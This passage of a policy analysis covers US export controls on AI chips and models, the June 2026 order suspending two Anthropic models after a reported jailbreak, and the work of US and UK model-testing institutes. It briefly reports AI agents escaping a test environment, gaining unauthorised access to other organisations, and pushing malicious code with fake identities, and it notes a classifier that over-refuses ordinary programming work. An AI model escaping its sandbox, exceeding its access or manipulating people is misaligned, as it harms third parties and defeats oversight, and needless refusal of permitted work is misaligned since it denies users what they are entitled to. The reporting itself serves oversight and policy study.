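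The argument is stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. When a company sells new chips to a foreign data centre, goods cross a border and BIS can reasonably ask who will use them. The January rule is even easier to defend, because exporters accept the conditions on remote users in order to get a licence. BIS has a weaker case when it orders a foreign company to get a licence to keep renting out machines the company already owns. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

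BIS also says that part of the ban is not new. An October 2023 rule restricted chip exports to other countries when the chips were "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now reads this as covering any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review's commentary objects that the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing. It adds that BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited such services to China. A company that relied on this statement would have a fair complaint if BIS punished it for past conduct.

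Foreign operators might comply even if a court eventually rejected BIS's claim of authority over existing services. They will want newer chips in a year or two, and BIS has warned that operators without a licence could face restrictions on future exports. Control over supply therefore gives BIS some influence where its legal authority is doubtful.

### Who would catch a breach

Under the rule, the data centre checks its customers, the seller checks the data centre, and BIS checks the seller. The seller and the data centre both earn money when the sale goes through, so BIS needs staff who can check what they report. BIS says in the January rule that it will routinely confirm what exporters certify. It estimates that the extra paperwork will take applicants 28.3 hours a year in total, but gives no figure for the staff it would need to do this confirmation work.

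The bureau's past cases better indicate what it can do. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into whether some of the chips had reached China, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. American agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, which the Korea Times reported was still open in November 2026. Megaspeed denies diverting chips.

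The case offers mixed evidence on BIS's enforcement. Its agents inspected data centres abroad, and its questions came shortly before Nvidia cut off the customer. But that customer had already received billions of dollars of chips, and critics have faulted the Commerce Department for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

BIS has imposed large fines on companies that broke other export rules. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for unlicensed shipments to China worth about $126 million. Cadence, a supplier of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million. Both penalties came years after the conduct, since Applied Materials made its shipments in 2021 and 2022 and Cadence's last violation was in 2020.

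BIS described the Applied Materials fine, at twice the value of the goods, as the legal maximum. If a seller makes a profit of 60 cents on each dollar of chips, an illegal sale worth $100 million earns it $60 million and risks a fine of $200 million. The fine deters the seller only if the chance of being caught and fined is at least 30 per cent, because below that the expected fine is smaller than the profit. Criminal charges and the loss of other licences would strengthen the deterrent. Cadence, for example, forfeited a further $45 million in a settlement with the Justice Department.

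The fine also falls on the supplier. A developer that has rented the chips for six months keeps the model it trained, even if BIS punishes the supplier several years later. Stopping the service early therefore matters more here than punishing the supplier afterwards, and that requires quick decisions about which data centres to inspect.

BIS may also lack the will to enforce the November rule, which it may not have wanted. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, and at their direction. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale sees evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

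Trade and foreign policy add to the doubt. The administration released the November rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he was due to meet President Xi. In July 2026 it had let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive advanced chips there without licences, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American infrastructure. A data-centre operator that has seen BIS abandon one chip rule and relax another within a year may reasonably wait before spending much on compliance. Fedasiuk supports the November rule, but he too expects its effect to depend on enforcement.

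### Security conditions and safety conditions

All three rules use access to chips to control what happens inside data centres, but none of their conditions is aimed at model safety.

| Condition | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, computer and staff security | January 2025 | Prevent theft and diversion |
| Cap on exports at half of American shipments | January 2026 | Protect American supply and keep a lead over China |
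| Laboratory test of chips | January 2026 | Confirm that the chips match the licence |
| Checks on remote users | January and November 2026 | Keep computing power from military users and restricted companies |
| Limits on passing on model weights | January 2025 and January 2026 | Control who obtains a model |
| Tests of models for dangerous abilities | None | Model safety |
| Reports of accidents or misuse | None | Model safety |

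Securing a model's weights reduces one safety risk, because a thief who steals the model can remove its safeguards. But a developer could satisfy every condition in the table and still release a model it had never tested. The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models used the same kind of power, but applied it to the models themselves.

The rules also do not cover most of the companies whose safety practices matter at the frontier. Chips that stay in the United States do not need a BIS export licence, and the November rule covers only foreign data centres. OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore train a model in Texas without meeting any of the rule's conditions. Under the rule's terms, a Chinese company that rents computing power from an American data centre can do the same, a gap that the 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have narrowed.

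Denying chips to Chinese developers could still affect safety indirectly. A larger lead would give American companies more time for precautions, but these rules don't require them to use it that way, and they would still be racing one another. The Chinese companies would fall further behind, and in the race experiment those who were behind tended towards unsafe development. Chinese companies would also have more reason to switch to Huawei's chips, over which an American licensing office has much less influence.

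A government that wanted to use export licences for safety could reuse parts of this system. For example, it could let a foreign data centre receive chips only if the developers who rent them have submitted their models to an independent test, with terms like those for the chip laboratories. This would cover developers who rely on American chips abroad, but the government would need a different legal power to cover the leading American developers at home.

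## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the export law behind the chip rules to two AI models made by Anthropic, and within hours nobody could use them. Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of powerful new models. By the end of the month both Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted limits on who could use their newest models, although the government had published no standard for either company to meet.

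### Voluntary testing before the order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements in 2024, renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements let CAISI test new models from all five companies before their public release.

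By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some work can happen in classified facilities. Any changes a developer makes afterwards are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to stop a release.

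The White House was meanwhile arguing about whether to go further. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that it postponed a nearly identical draft of the executive order in late May. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) attributes weeks of delay to infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be.

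Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to design the review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use a classified test to decide whether a model was good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom it would choose with officials. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although some news reports say they run up to the later public release.

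Under section 3, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers, which included the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Some accounts confuse Mythos 5 with an earlier Mythos model that Anthropic restricted in April.

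At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. The requirement covered its own foreign employees in the United States, because export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as sending it to that person's country. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026).

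The order restricted access by foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order's terms also shut out the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

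Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. In it, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a particular export needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but S&P Global (2026) reports that they do not have to approve a letter that creates a new licence requirement.

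### The disputed jailbreak

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon had a reason to keep quiet, because it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. The administration says Amazon raised the problem anyway, but Kessler would not confirm a press report that Amazon's chief executive had taken it to the White House.

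David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said in the government's defense that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the government had issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also reports Anthropic's reply that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor weaknesses that were already known.

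Anthropic later reported that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the exploit task on eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it.

If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but the government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's tests.

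### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick restored access in two stages. In a letter on 26 June, he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it again. The letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, left the restrictions on Fable in place. On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

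Lutnick set out what Anthropic had accepted in a letter seen by Reuters. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three undertakings: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own account is more specific:

- The government gets earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers.
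- Anthropic tells officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and lets them test the repairs.
- It sets up teams for joint research and gives the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing.
- It helps to write a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. However, the classifier refuses harmless requests more often in ordinary programming work.

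It is hard to tell how much of this the order achieved. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it describes the commitments as a mix of existing practice and new proposals. The new classifier is the clearest change, but if Anthropic's tests were sound, the gap it closed mattered little.

Resource-based leverage usually depends on a company needing something the government controls. The offer of compute reverses this, because a government evaluator that came to rely on it would need something from the company it was testing.

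### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI for a restricted launch of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to officials for about a month. According to Axios' source, the offices acted because the model had abilities like those of Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

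Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, and that OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch but not to need approval for each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI says more mildly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It calls the arrangement a short-term step and objects to making it the normal process.

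Nobody has reported a licence order against OpenAI. The company accepted the request two weeks after Anthropic lost both its new models, while Fable was still offline. The Anthropic order may not have been decisive, because OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate. It was helping to design the new review and hoped for a wide release within weeks. But it could also see that refusing might bring a similar order.

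### Why the voluntary review is hard to refuse

Four parts of the government had a role in these two cases, and only one of them held a sanction.

| Body | What it does | What it can do to a developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Nothing directly |
| NSA | Decides which models the review covers | Nothing under the June order |
| The two White House offices | Asked OpenAI to limit its release | Ask again, or turn to the Commerce Department |
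| Commerce Secretary and BIS | Control exports | Require a licence immediately |

When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the executive order. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives think bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if somebody raised a safety concern afterwards.

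The threat of such an order is unusually strong. The government took away permission to serve foreign users, and a developer has no close substitute because only the US government can grant an American export licence. A public release can't be hidden, so regulators are nearly certain to detect it. The sanction also came quickly. It took effect three days after Anthropic launched the models, whereas BIS fined Applied Materials years after the shipments in question.

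Cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which had given the government a preview and had officials' help in testing Fable's safeguards before release. That weakens the reason to join a review, which depends on how far joining lowers the chance of a shutdown. As an invented example, suppose a shutdown costs a developer $500 million, and its chance is 30 per cent if the developer skips the review and 20 per cent if it takes part. Taking part is then worth $50 million. If a clear, published standard cut the second figure to 5 per cent, taking part would be worth $125 million. Such a standard would therefore help the government secure cooperation, as well as being fairer to developers.

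Lutnick also kept the right to reopen the decision. In his June letters he said that he could change the list of approved organisations "at any time", and that the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. The threat of renewed restrictions gives Anthropic a reason to meet its commitments, although the department alone judges whether it has. The power to respond to changed circumstances adds no further incentive, because circumstances can change whatever Anthropic does.

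Since Anthropic also agreed to cooperate on future models, it will negotiate each new launch knowing that the department can restore the old restriction. It has little to gain from disputing a request about one model if the answer could affect three others. The government is also constrained, because a long ban on a leading model could, as Rozenshtein points out, shake confidence in the American AI industry, and it did lift the controls in less than three weeks. Some outlets attribute the reversal to industry pressure and fear of foreign rivals, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this explanation as analysis that officials have not confirmed. Developers may conclude that a shutdown of several months is unlikely, but even a few weeks would hurt a developer when competitors keep overtaking one another.

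### CAISI inside the Commerce Department

BIS relies on others to examine models. When a member of the House committee pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled this and named CAISI. CAISI can't punish anyone itself, but BIS can, and both answer to Lutnick. On paper, then, BIS could readily back CAISI's findings with penalties.

It is doubtful whether the two offices worked together that way in June. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published its own finding. If its researchers already held this opinion on 12 June, Lutnick acted despite it or thought one gap outweighed it; if they formed it later, he acted before CAISI had finished its evaluation.

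CAISI's position is insecure. No statute establishes it, and bills to give it permanent legal standing have not passed. Its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the post after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked that he had worked at Anthropic. On 10 June, two days before the export order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed claims that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The executive order doesn't mention CAISI. It has the NSA decide which models to cover, and the Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of those consulted.

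These changes reduce CAISI's public role more than its technical work, since it kept testing Anthropic's safeguards through June. But if the results are unpublished, developers can't use them to learn what the government considers safe, and no one else can use them to judge whether an order was justified. BIS, by contrast, was asking Congress in July to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million.

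Sharing a department with BIS may also make CAISI's work harder. Developers hand over models with the safeguards removed because the arrangement is cooperative. If a bad result can lead to a licence order within days, they have a reason to share less or to delay sharing.

### The legal authority

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

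Each ground needs the model to be something BIS controls, and needs a user's access to count as an export. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might mean:

- **The model's weights.** These fit export law best, because they are a piece of technology that somebody could copy and send abroad. But they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people who might repair the flaw.
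- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack could count as controlled information. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.
- **Any use at all.** This is how Anthropic described the order, and it has the least support in earlier practice.

BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, a position that now also complicates its rule on rented chips. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, because access alone does not reveal how the technology works. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for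 every foreigner in every country.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Members of Congress also questioned the new use of export law in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). But the settlement with Anthropic does not rest on a court ruling, so the next developer to receive such an order will have to decide whether to obey it without knowing if it is lawful.

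### Whether the intervention was justified

The best argument for the order is that it was fast. The voluntary review was still weeks from completion, and no statute gave the government a quick way to stop an unsafe model. If officials believed hundreds of millions of people had access to a powerful hacking tool with a flawed safeguard, waiting for a new rule would have been reckless. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts.

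Events in July strengthened the general concern by showing that such models can break into real systems. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* reports that OpenAI confirmed its software had escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. These incidents are weak evidence about the Amazon jailbreak, because they happened during the companies' own tests and none involved a member of the public getting round Fable's safeguards.

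Anthropic objected to the standard the government applied, not to the government having a power to block releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay days before the letter, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over one narrow example would halt almost all new releases if the same standard were applied to every company.

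Rozenshtein notes that the government was reportedly not preparing similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order against a company he was already fighting. The later request to OpenAI weakens the charge that officials had singled Anthropic out, but does not eliminate it, because OpenAI received a request before launch and Anthropic received a threat of prosecution after it.

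Members of both parties criticised the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican member, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. OpenAI had to satisfy two White House offices and the Commerce Secretary, while the NSA was preparing a separate classified test.

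Foreign customers bore much of the burden. Solicitors Journal (2026) explains that standard contracts often let an AI provider stop service on a government's order while still requiring the customer to pay. European politicians called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own systems. Building them would eventually weaken that power.

Substitutes also limit the order's security benefit. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cites two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. An attacker cut off from Fable could use one of those systems instead. By late June, Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, was warning that restricting access to the best American models put the country's lead at risk.

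The need for speed can justify a short stop on incomplete evidence, but not an order "until further notice" without reasons, a published test or a review date. The government could still have acted on the evening of 12 June with an order that lapsed after two weeks unless officials produced their findings.

### The review by late 2026

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework. An official told reporters that the work had met its deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document or disclose the measures it would use or the starting date.

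Officials described the framework privately to AI companies the next day. It covers American models that have state-of-the-art hacking abilities and are closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer. Ramkumar's sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. They also expected disputes between developers and the White House over what counts as state of the art.

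Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. Ramkumar describes this as an exemption for American companies, while The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that it also covers Chinese models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), also relying on unnamed sources, reports that the government might review exempt models later if their abilities improved sharply.

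The government has a competitive reason for exempting open models. American companies are trying to offer an alternative to cheap Chinese open models, and a review could slow them down. From a safety point of view, however, the exemption covers the wrong models. The Commerce Department could stop people using Fable because every request went through Anthropic's servers. Once a company has published a model's weights, the government can't recall the copies, so a test before release is its last chance to act. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made a different objection, that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

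Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the flexible approach in August. He argued that formal regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours of completing the legislative process. Obsolescence is a fair concern for detailed technical limits, but it is a weaker reason for secrecy about who decides, what they test and how a developer can appeal, since none of these needs to change with every new model.

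By October the government had still not published a definition of a covered model or criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both write the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments because they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for partners.

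### The Pentagon's pressure to loosen safeguards

Anthropic was already in conflict with the Defense Department over safeguards that officials considered too strict. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow fully automated killing or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump and Hegseth gave the government six months to stop using its products.

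The department holds that a supplier should not restrict lawful uses of a tool the government has bought. Anthropic holds that it may decide which uses of its models are too dangerous to support, and it challenged the designation in court. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", and Rozenshtein considers it legally dubious, unlike the export order. Two lawsuits were unresolved in early May. The Mondaq commentary described the litigation as continuing in the summer, with decisions expected in late summer or autumn.

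In the Pentagon dispute, the government was using its power as a customer, which gave it less influence than its power over exports because Anthropic could keep selling to everyone else. The company held out against the Pentagon for months but obeyed the Commerce Department the same evening. The two disputes also involved different safeguards. Those in the Pentagon dispute restrict what the military may do with a model, while those in the export dispute are meant to stop members of the public from using it to hack. Even so, by June 2026, a developer deciding how strict to make its safeguards had seen the government punish the same company for refusing to relax some safeguards and for failing to perfect others.

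The government has proposed contract terms that would let it use any AI tool it buys as it chooses. If the terms take effect, every other developer that wants federal business will face the choice that the Pentagon gave Anthropic.

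## How the UK AI Security Institute tests models without legal powers

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has far more money than CAISI, its American counterpart. But CAISI belongs to a department that can block exports, and the British Institute has no partner with such power. A developer that refuses to hand over a model breaks no law, and the Institute cannot delay the release, so it depends on offering developers something they want.

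### Money and staff

Journalists often call the Institute the best-funded body of its kind, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. A column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, says the government gave it £240 million in 2025 and puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The second figure is plausible, since AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly £60 million.

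The £240 million is less certain. At £66 million a year it would last about three and a half years, which would fit a multi-year settlement. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the last Spending Review, the government's multi-year budget plan, put only £200 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services combined. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports £360 million of government backing, perhaps because it includes earlier funding.

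The government announced a further £120 million in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes this as additional investment in testing, research and technical standards, but does not give a period. Spread over three years, it would increase the reported budget by £40 million a year, or about 60 per cent. The Star's £360 million figure cannot include the new money because it was published in May, although £240 million and £120 million happen to add up to the same total.

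The AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that the Institute had over a hundred technical experts, which is a large team for a government evaluator. But its reported budget is only a little over 1 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. The Institute could not train its own frontier model to study, so it needs the developers' models.

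The Institute also depends on ministers. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed the Institute, and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Such departures are a serious risk for the Institute because its main asset is scarce expertise.

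### What each side gets

The Institute can draw on knowledge that private testers would struggle to get. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the Institute's partners, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the Home Office. A developer may not know whether its model's answer about a chemical weapon is accurate enough to be dangerous, and government specialists are better placed to judge. A developer can also tell customers and politicians that a public body has tested its model.

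In return, developers let the Institute test their models, often before release. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan (2025) described this as voluntary collaboration and said the Institute had tested over 30 models since it opened. The government learns early what the models can do and can compare companies that would not share such results with one another.

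DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of this work. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. The time the Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

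Research grants to outside groups can pay for studies that no developer would buy, such as one that might show a common safeguard to be useless. They also draw researchers towards the funder's priorities. When DSIT renamed the Institute, it said the Institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who study discrimination by AI systems would probably have to look for funding elsewhere.

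The October package also put £60 million into a separate government scheme that buys research and development, partly for AI security and assurance. These purchases give small testing companies a paying customer, while grants mostly help academics, but neither puts much pressure on frontier developers.

### From testing to action

The Institute's evaluation of Anthropic's first Mythos model, in April 2026, illustrates what the government gains from access. According to The Star, the Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Its testers found that the model was markedly better at cyber offence than earlier models.

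UK ministers quickly used the findings to warn company leaders, in the *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (15 April 2026), that AI models could now find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, work that previously needed rare expertise. Businesses could start repairing their systems while Anthropic still restricted access to the model.

That evaluation led to a public warning, but there is no published account of a change to Mythos itself. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* states that the Institute's findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment", but it doesn't identify any model or fix. The 40-fold improvement in jailbreak resistance is consistent with this claim but does not prove it, because developers also strengthen safeguards for their own reasons.

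Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that early testing can miss flaws. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Lords minister said the Institute's early access to the model had served to identify risks in advance, but Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June export order. Anthropic considered the flaw minor, so it may be unfair to call this a failure of the Institute's tests. Still, a clean result from the Institute evidently does not settle whether a safeguard is good enough, or stop another government that disagrees from acting against the developer.

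The Institute has also published findings that embarrassed the partners that supply its models, which suggests it isn't only trying to please them. In August 2026 it reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had misbehaved in routine testing. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

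### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let the Institute test the model beforehand, despite giving access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the Institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that the Institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release.

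The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in access in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. According to The Indian Express, the Institute wrote Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. De Zoete added that the Institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and that its relationships let it test those that marked an industry-wide jump in capability.

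On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had sought a wider restriction, asking both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the Institute until American officials had reviewed them. The office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's unnamed sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment.

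On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that the Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This followed work with developers and the American government, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

| Claim | Who made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | The Institute's director | On the record |
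| No organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, as the Institute relayed it | On the record, but second-hand |
| The White House asked two developers to hold back new models | Unnamed American and British sources | Press report |
| The Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office and the director | On the record |
| The Institute is testing Gemini 4 Argon | The AI minister | On the record |

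Google's cooperation does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in the Politico report, had resumed theirs. Narayan did not list the other models or say that the Institute had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said he was very confident that the Institute would be able to test the latest models, but also that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

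The reported request was for a delay, though some headlines made it sound like a ban. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the American official told Politico such a delay had been the policy for every new frontier model. That could be true even though the Institute tested Mythos, Fable and Astra early, if American testers went first.

A delay can still make the Institute's tests less useful. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before its public release and the Institute must wait for the full 30-day American review, the Institute has ten days left to test it. The Mythos work suggests that ten days is enough for a useful assessment of hacking ability, but the developer would have little time to fix anything the Institute found.

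### Why the Institute could not insist

The Institute has little to threaten developers with because it has almost nothing to withdraw. A developer that refuses to work with it loses some expert advice and some credibility, but can replace much of both by going to another evaluator. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September, as the British complaint spread, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

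The American government can withdraw something much more valuable, as Anthropic learned in June. A company that received conflicting requests from the British and American governments three months later had an obvious reason to follow the American one. It seems less likely that Anthropic was punishing the Institute for its August findings, because those findings also embarrassed OpenAI, which still supplied Astra.

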